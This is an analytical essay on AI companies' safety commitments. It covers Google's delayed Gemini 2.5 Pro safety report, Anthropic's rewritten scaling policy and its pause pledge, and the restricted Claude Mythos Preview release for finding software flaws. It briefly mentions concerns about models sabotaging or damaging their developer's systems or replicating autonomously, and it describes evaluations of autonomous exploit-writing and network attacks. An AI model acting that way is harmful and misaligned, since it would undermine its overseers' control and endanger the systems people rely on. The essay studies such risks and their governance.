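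Waiting would probably have cost Google little money, since it earns most of its income from advertising, but it had more reason to worry about its position against OpenAI and Anthropic. When Google gave free users access to the model, it wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first and fastest had grown. This pressure explains the speed of the release better than the missing model card, because if the test results existed on 25 March, Google could have published them that day without delaying the release.

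### The "experimental" label

Google first publicly defended releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card by saying that it was not yet a full product. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". As TIME summarised her argument, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and publishes a model card when the production version launches. Doshi also said that Google had already run safety tests.

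This argument has some merit. Companies learn from staged releases, and a detailed report on a version that will change within weeks may soon be out of date. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May. If it had given the model only to a few hundred outside testers, few people would have expected a full report on the first day.

But the release was already broad by the time Doshi spoke. Google had been selling subscribers access to the model since launch day and had begun rolling it out to its hundreds of millions of free users. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in April* reports that the company moved the model to "public preview" and raised developers' usage limits later in April. Calling the model experimental did not change how it would answer someone who asked how to make a weapon.

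A model can also keep the label indefinitely. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, the previous model in the same line, because Google released it "as an experimental model only," according to a footnote. If a card is due only at the production launch, a model that stays experimental never needs a card, however many people use it.

Google has shown that it can choose to delay a release for safety testing. When it announced Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro, it said it was "taking extra time" for safety tests and expert advice because the mode was defining the frontier (Google's *Gemini 2.5*). It had made similar claims about 2.5 Pro's capabilities in March, but released that model within days to anyone with the app.

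In later statements Google dropped the distinction and denied breaking a promise. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan in April that any suggestion it had done so was "inaccurate". The company has since maintained that it is meeting its commitments.

### The letter from parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, five months after the release, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in a letter to its chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside organisations that test each model and give the dates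 of their tests.

The letter is a little unfair about the reports because it describes a "minimal" card that appeared a month after release but omits the update of 28 April. By August the dangerous-capability results had been public for four months, and Google had also published a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

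Its complaint about outside testers is much stronger. In the April update Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and in the section on weapons it reported only its own results. For months Google did not answer journalists who asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had examined the model. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain this kind of outside involvement.

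When TIME asked again in August, Google said it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. But it had given the institute access only after 25 March, too late for any findings to affect the initial release. The government learned about the model at about the same time as the public. Google may not have broken its word by leaving the government out, because under the Seoul text companies need only consider outside results "as appropriate".

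The UK government said little about whether Google had complied. When a member of parliament asked for its assessment in July, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers. UK Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the exchange. The government had no legal power to demand a report. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 plans for a law had been delayed. California and the European Union have since made some of this reporting compulsory.

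Google has done better since, as far as outsiders can tell. Its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated 2 September 2026, the day the model came out. It is less clear whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced with restricted access on 30 September 2026, had a card at launch. Its card shows an update on 13 October, which could be a revision or the first version. Google's list gives only the latest date for each card, so it is a poor record of whether a report was on time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it now gives 27 June 2025, with no sign of the dispute in April.

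### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. It had signed the Seoul commitments. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, it had also published a risk management framework. Google, too, had made a promise and written a policy.

TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish anything on Grok 4's safety. The model card is dated 20 August, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it after that date. In both cases, people had been using the model for weeks before they could read about its tests.

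The newsletter Transformer had explained in Google's case why a gap between release and safety report matters even if the model turns out to be harmless. Without a report, nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran no safety tests or was slow to write up the results. When companies regulate themselves, publication is the only check on whether they do the testing.

Google and xAI were not unusual. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. Four of the largest developers shared this habit within about six months, so it is hard to blame on one careless company. Each could also see that the others had faced no penalty beyond some bad press.

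### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tries to increase the effect of bad press on developers. Twice a year, it has a panel of outside experts grade the leading developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies in six areas. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" because it believes competition may otherwise reward profits over safety.

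In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. OpenAI led on risk assessment, where the reviewers credited it with a wider range of tests and more varied work with outside testers. Google had been weakest in these areas with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

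The grades need to be read with care because they reflect the judgement of a panel chosen by an organisation with strong views about AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores, 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, do not certify how safely any particular model behaves, because they mix technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. A company with a well-behaved model could get a poor grade because it publishes little. The Index is therefore a better guide to how far outsiders can check a company than to how dangerous its products are. It is still relevant to Google and xAI, because their critics were complaining about how little outsiders could check.

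Ranks are even less reliable. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same edition, but a company's rank can change because its rivals changed. The institute also remarks that Mistral came last although the European Union leads on AI regulation. Mistral's rank is weak evidence about whether that regulation works, since the EU's rules also apply to American companies that sell there.

The Index's reviewers noticed that several companies had changed their promises, though the Index does not directly measure whether companies keep them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers also found the same four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Critics can accuse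 a company that publishes a safety report late of breaking a promise it still claims to hold, but they have nothing to hold the company to if it has rewritten the promise.

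## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it was dropped

Anthropic's pledge to pause, made in September 2023 and dropped in February 2026, is the best-known promise that an AI company has rewritten. Anthropic argued that if one company stops alone, less careful rivals take the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already included reservations about rivals in their own safety frameworks.

### The if-then rule of 2023

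The first *Responsible Scaling Policy* required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place before going further if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 would apply once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. It required security that would probably stop criminal and terrorist groups from stealing the model's weights, and safeguards that expert testers could not get around to obtain seriously dangerous help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

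Because of this rule, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build powerful models outran its ability to build the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic planned to test each model during training, every time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, and every three months after that to catch later improvements. It designed the tests to trigger well before the danger point, so a model that triggered one should still be safe while staff decided what to do. If the next set of safeguards was not ready, training had to stop. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic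 also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

In a footnote, Anthropic rejected in advance the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing toward an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it greatly widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026).

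For its last 16 months, Anthropic's pledge to pause depended on what rivals did. Anthropic put that condition in a footnote, while the first page of the May 2025 version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers understandably took this as binding. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

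### How the rule worked in practice

In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were unlikely to help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These include filters to block help with such weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy. The filters need work from many teams, including the engineers who run the servers and the staff who handle customers' complaints. Most of these people have other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership helped safety staff get their time.

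The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly, because staff disagreed about whether it required protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic settled this by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, which it called a minor revision. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and he may be right. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it came into use, which is when a rule of this kind is supposed to impose a burden on the company.

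The later levels would have been far more burdensome. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a US research organisation, judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

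The pledge gave staff a motive to find that their models were not dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop, at great cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready, but he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

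Outsiders cannot check that, but one published decision suggests how hard the judgments had become. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had the risks under control. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic would have been much more tempted to read doubtful evidence generously at the next threshold, where the policy might have required a pause.

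### What replaced the pledge

In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and to extend them to more uses if a model could help experts create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The more demanding measures, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it will promote them but cannot commit to following them alone.

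It still promises to delay models in some circumstances, but these depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
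| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first two commitments apply only to models at that level. Anthropic also does not promise to wait in the case that worried it most, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. It clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it would have had that freedom without any policy. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still included the list of commitments about competitors.

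To make up for the lost pledge, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. One is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers all its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report has to explain why the benefits of continuing justify the dangers, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This is a useful check because executives under competitive pressure are most likely to use that argument, though both bodies are part of Anthropic's own structure.

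Outside review of a Risk Report is required only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic has little experience with such reviews and that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and may donate to the nonprofits that could do them. Anthropic was trying out voluntary reviews in the meantime.

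The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, research on the models' behaviour, and public policy. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of the first goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how its data retention policies affect its safeguards. Both are modest achievements compared with a pledge to stop until it is safe. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for what they should achieve, which should be harder to meet and more informative.

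### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign*.

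Anthropic had also expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and rivals to act. But by 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, and the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. If Anthropic paused while the evidence was unclear, he argues, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

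In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky answers that he always expected the first version to need revision, and that critics should judge each change on its merits. That is a reasonable way to treat an internal plan but a less convincing way to treat a public commitment, which people rely on because they expect it to hold even after a change of mind.

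Williams and Freund worry that if Anthropic never pauses, the world will lose a convincing warning. A pause would have hurt the company so much that everyone would have believed it was frightened, and they doubt that a Risk Report will have the same effect if it concludes the danger is high and then defends going ahead. Still, they came to like the rewrite more as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

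Williams and Freund are more critical of Anthropic for not making other promises, such as guaranteeing a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. This seems to me the strongest objection, because a company can do these things without stopping development, so the fear of falling behind is a poor excuse. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it.

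Chris Painter of METR, which helped develop the idea behind such policies, liked the emphasis on public risk reports. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits gradually accepts more danger. A fixed threshold makes that harder, though Anthropic's experience suggests that staff can argue for a long time about whether it has been reached.

The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good argument against a pledge that a company enforces on itself, but a weaker one against pledges in general. The pressure arose because Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted them and stood to lose from a bad result. Anthropic could have relieved it either by having another organisation run and interpret the tests or by removing the consequence of a bad result. Anthropic would reply that few organisations were ready to do the job.

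Engadget pointed out that on the day Anthropic published the new policy, news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening the company with penalties unless it gave the military unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion that month. The Pentagon's threat probably did not cause the policy change, since Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year and the dispute with Hegseth was about how the military could use Claude. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out, because the official reason, the fear of falling behind, is partly commercial. The board approved the change after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

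### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a clause for the same problem. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

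The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser. Google presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It warns that its own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

OpenAI's version has the advantage of requiring the company to say publicly when it uses the clause. But "stronger than the rival's" is a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. Three companies with clauses like these could lower their protections in turn, each truthfully citing another as the reason.

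### An illustrative example with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a risky model and must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait for better safeguards or release now. The numbers are each developer's profit, in arbitrary units.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
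| **A releases** | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B waits, A gets 9 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. So A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both release and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a regulator fines any developer that releases early. Before any fine, releasing gains A 3 if B waits (9 instead of 6) and 2 if B releases (4 instead of 2), so an expected penalty above 3 makes waiting the better choice in both cases. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the expected penalty is half the fine, so the fine has to be above 6. If the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, each developer does better by doing the opposite of the other, so one is likely to wait while the other releases and takes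 most of the market.

In reality, companies release models again and again, so each can punish the other later. Suppose A and B both wait until one releases early, after which both release every time. The company that released early gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round. It loses overall if it values each round at more than 60 percent of the one before. But the threat of punishment works only if each company can see what the other is doing and they don't expect one model to decide the race for good.

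Reputation and customers can also change the numbers. A public pledge works like a fine if a company that broke it would lose staff, sales or trust worth more than 3. Hospitals or banks that pay extra for a safer model raise the reward for waiting. Companies do sometimes pause alone, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026.

A developer two years ahead loses little by waiting a few months, which is why Anthropic could promise to delay when it has a clear lead. A developer that is behind may not want even a pause that everyone joins, because it would be agreeing to stay behind. Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of today's industry because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If so, another company's restraint would not persuade them to pause, and some outside force would have to make them.

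The table also leaves out everyone except the two developers. If an early release lets someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people whose losses are not counted in either company's number.

### Calls to slow down together

If stopping alone is futile, companies could instead agree to stop together. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees, called for joint slowing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed by itself only to the first. The other two need partners, so this is consistent with the company's position since February.

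The first step could still help with the others. A promise to wait if rivals wait is of little use when nobody can see what the rivals are doing. Karnofsky had complained that Anthropic could hardly judge its competitors' safeguards or their unreleased models. Evaluators with inside access might provide some of that information.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the pledge on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay without a pact, but not that companies will do so when they would lose the lead. President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, according to Axios, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

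His attitude matters because companies may need the government's help to slow down lawfully. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a joint delay of new models could look like such an agreement. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that the ban protected public safety. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid this problem and would also cover companies unwilling to join an agreement.

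The agreements that followed in September 2026 were much more limited. The United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a further round of talks. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, so a company that released a model too early would face no legal penalty under it.

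## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from general sale

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. It said it did not plan to put the model on general sale, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important systems before such tools spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so by its own account the company could have sold the model without breaking that policy.

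### What the tests found

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, the day the rewritten policy took effect. They had first spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour because they worried that it might damage Anthropic's own systems. The company had never made such a check before using a model internally. Staff then found that the model could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits, the code an attacker needs to take advantage of a flaw.

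*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put it in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it to find a security flaw and left it to work alone. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on that system cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

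The clearest comparison with an earlier model used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this skill as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which customers pay for, so the company probably could not have removed the skill and sold the rest.

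Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, so it could later prove what it had found and when. It also claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, but that figure relied on the model's own ratings. Hired experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

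The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

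AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested later, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The research group Epoch AI identifies this stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first result, from testing before deployment, understated the capability of the model already in use, and a government tester with early access can still examine a weaker model than the one the company delivers.

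### Choosing the partners

Anthropic called the access scheme Project Glasswing and decided who could join. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's terms allowed all of them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

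Participants could draw on up to $100 million in usage credits. After that they would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. (A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Critics could say that Anthropic favoured large companies close to it in choosing these partners. All eleven launch partners are American. In her interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Bloomberg's Emily Chang counted Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's biggest backers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

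Anthropic could hardly protect most of the world's phones and computers without Apple, Google and Microsoft, and when these companies fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A small firm or a foreign hospital running Windows gains from Microsoft's access to the model, but none of the partners will examine software that it wrote itself. The choice of the largest partners is therefore easy to defend, but it is harder to decide how long everyone else should have to wait for access.

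Anthropic made some provision for open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone can use, often as volunteers. It gave $4 million to open-source organisations and invited maintainers to apply for access. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that partners could also scan open-source code. Still, most maintainers had to apply or rely on someone else to scan their code, and then fix whatever turned up. Anthropic had people check reports by hand to avoid swamping maintainers, but this slowed the repairs.

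Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. On 6 October 2026 it introduced three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Security professionals outside the original group can apply for any of the three, but Anthropic still runs the programme.

### What governments could do

Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials, and it gave government organisations access for testing before the announcement. These officials and organisations could learn about the model and argue their views, but in late April the White House tried to do more than that.

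Anthropic wanted to give access to about 70 organisations beyond the original 50 or so. An unnamed official confirmed to The Edge Singapore that administration officials had told the company they disagreed. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, they objected that wider access might lead to misuse and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency was already using the model, so the White House was acting partly as a regulator and partly as a customer protecting its own access.

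Anthropic had good reason to listen even to an informal objection from the White House. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the government in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic was fighting these measures in court. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House was making peace with the company because its models were too powerful to ignore. The White House was also considering executive action that might cover the government's use of such systems.

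In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the preview, roughly twice the number the White House had opposed adding, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Officials may have changed their minds, or Anthropic may have gone ahead without their agreement.

One of their worries already had some support. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. In Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating possible access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it had no indication the activity had spread further. Bloomberg's source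 said the group was not using the model for cybersecurity purposes. That is reassuring about those people, but they got in on the first day, when the fewest users were authorised, and every new partner and every contractor a partner employs gives intruders another possible way in.

### Was it a sacrifice?

Amodei told Chang that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially, but he gave no figure that would let outsiders judge how much. The company's revenue shows no obvious damage. Revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, before the announcement. The blogger mitchens84 (2026), summarising a Bloomberg interview with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, put the annual run rate in early June at $47 billion, five times its level five months earlier. If that second-hand figure is right, the $100 million in credits was less than one day's revenue and would have cost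 Anthropic less than that to provide, so any serious sacrifice was in the sales it gave up.

The size of those sales would have depended on whether Anthropic had the chips to serve more customers. If it had none to spare, running Mythos Preview for new customers would have taken computing time from customers paying for Opus, and holding the model back would have cost Anthropic little. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported in May that people increasingly suspected a shortage of computing power was the motive, partly because Anthropic's services had become notably unreliable. Anthropic maintained that its only motive was safety. OpenAI told investors that computing power was the real reason, according to Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, but as a rival, OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so.

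There is better evidence than OpenAI's word that Anthropic was short of computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and other officials also believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and that new supply deals would take time to help. The price also suggests a shortage, since $25 per million input tokens was about five times what Anthropic charged for Opus. Smith reports in *Anthropic's Next Flagship Claude Mythos Delayed by Compute Intensity, 'Spud' Expected First* that, according to a leaked company text, the model had to become "much more efficient" before a general release. That would be strong evidence if confirmed, but the article is marked as AI-generated and deserves little weight on its own.

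Anthropic's computing capacity was probably tight. The company told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint", but it was answering a question about a few dozen extra organisations, and a company could easily have enough capacity for those but not for the general public. Amodei denied having bought too little computing power by any reasonable standard, but he had planned for it to grow tenfold in a year, and revenue then grew at a pace equivalent to 80-fold.

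A shortage of chips does not explain everything Anthropic did. It could have rationed the model by price or set strict usage limits, as companies usually do, without confining customers to cybersecurity work. When it began selling a model of this class in June, it reserved the version without the relevant safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Both versions had the same underlying model and the same price, so limited computing power does not explain well why Anthropic restricted only one of them. The safety motive was probably real, and the shortage made it easier to act on.

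### Was it marketing?

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, is less charitable. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later anyone could buy a version with some guardrails added. He describes the sequence correctly, but the jump in valuation is weak evidence of a publicity stunt, because revenue that triples in a quarter would also attract investors.

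The marketing charge is more serious if Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. It placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (range 3 to 13 months). Some sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that many of these sceptics were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or using tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

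The evidence for Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

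Some of the public excitement was overstated, but a model that can turn flaws into attacks this reliably gives defenders less time to make repairs. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compares the decision to withhold the model with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019, when nobody knew what a fluent text generator might do. Anthropic, by contrast, was acting on a specific danger it had observed. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* also accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified.

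Whatever its motive, the restriction may well have created demand, because withholding a powerful product from most buyers can be effective advertising. If so, a less scrupulous company could seek the same attention by claiming a danger it has not found, and customers would have trouble recognizing the false claim without tests like AISI's.

### The general release

In April Anthropic said it wanted to sell models of this class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards, to selected partners, starting with those in Glasswing.

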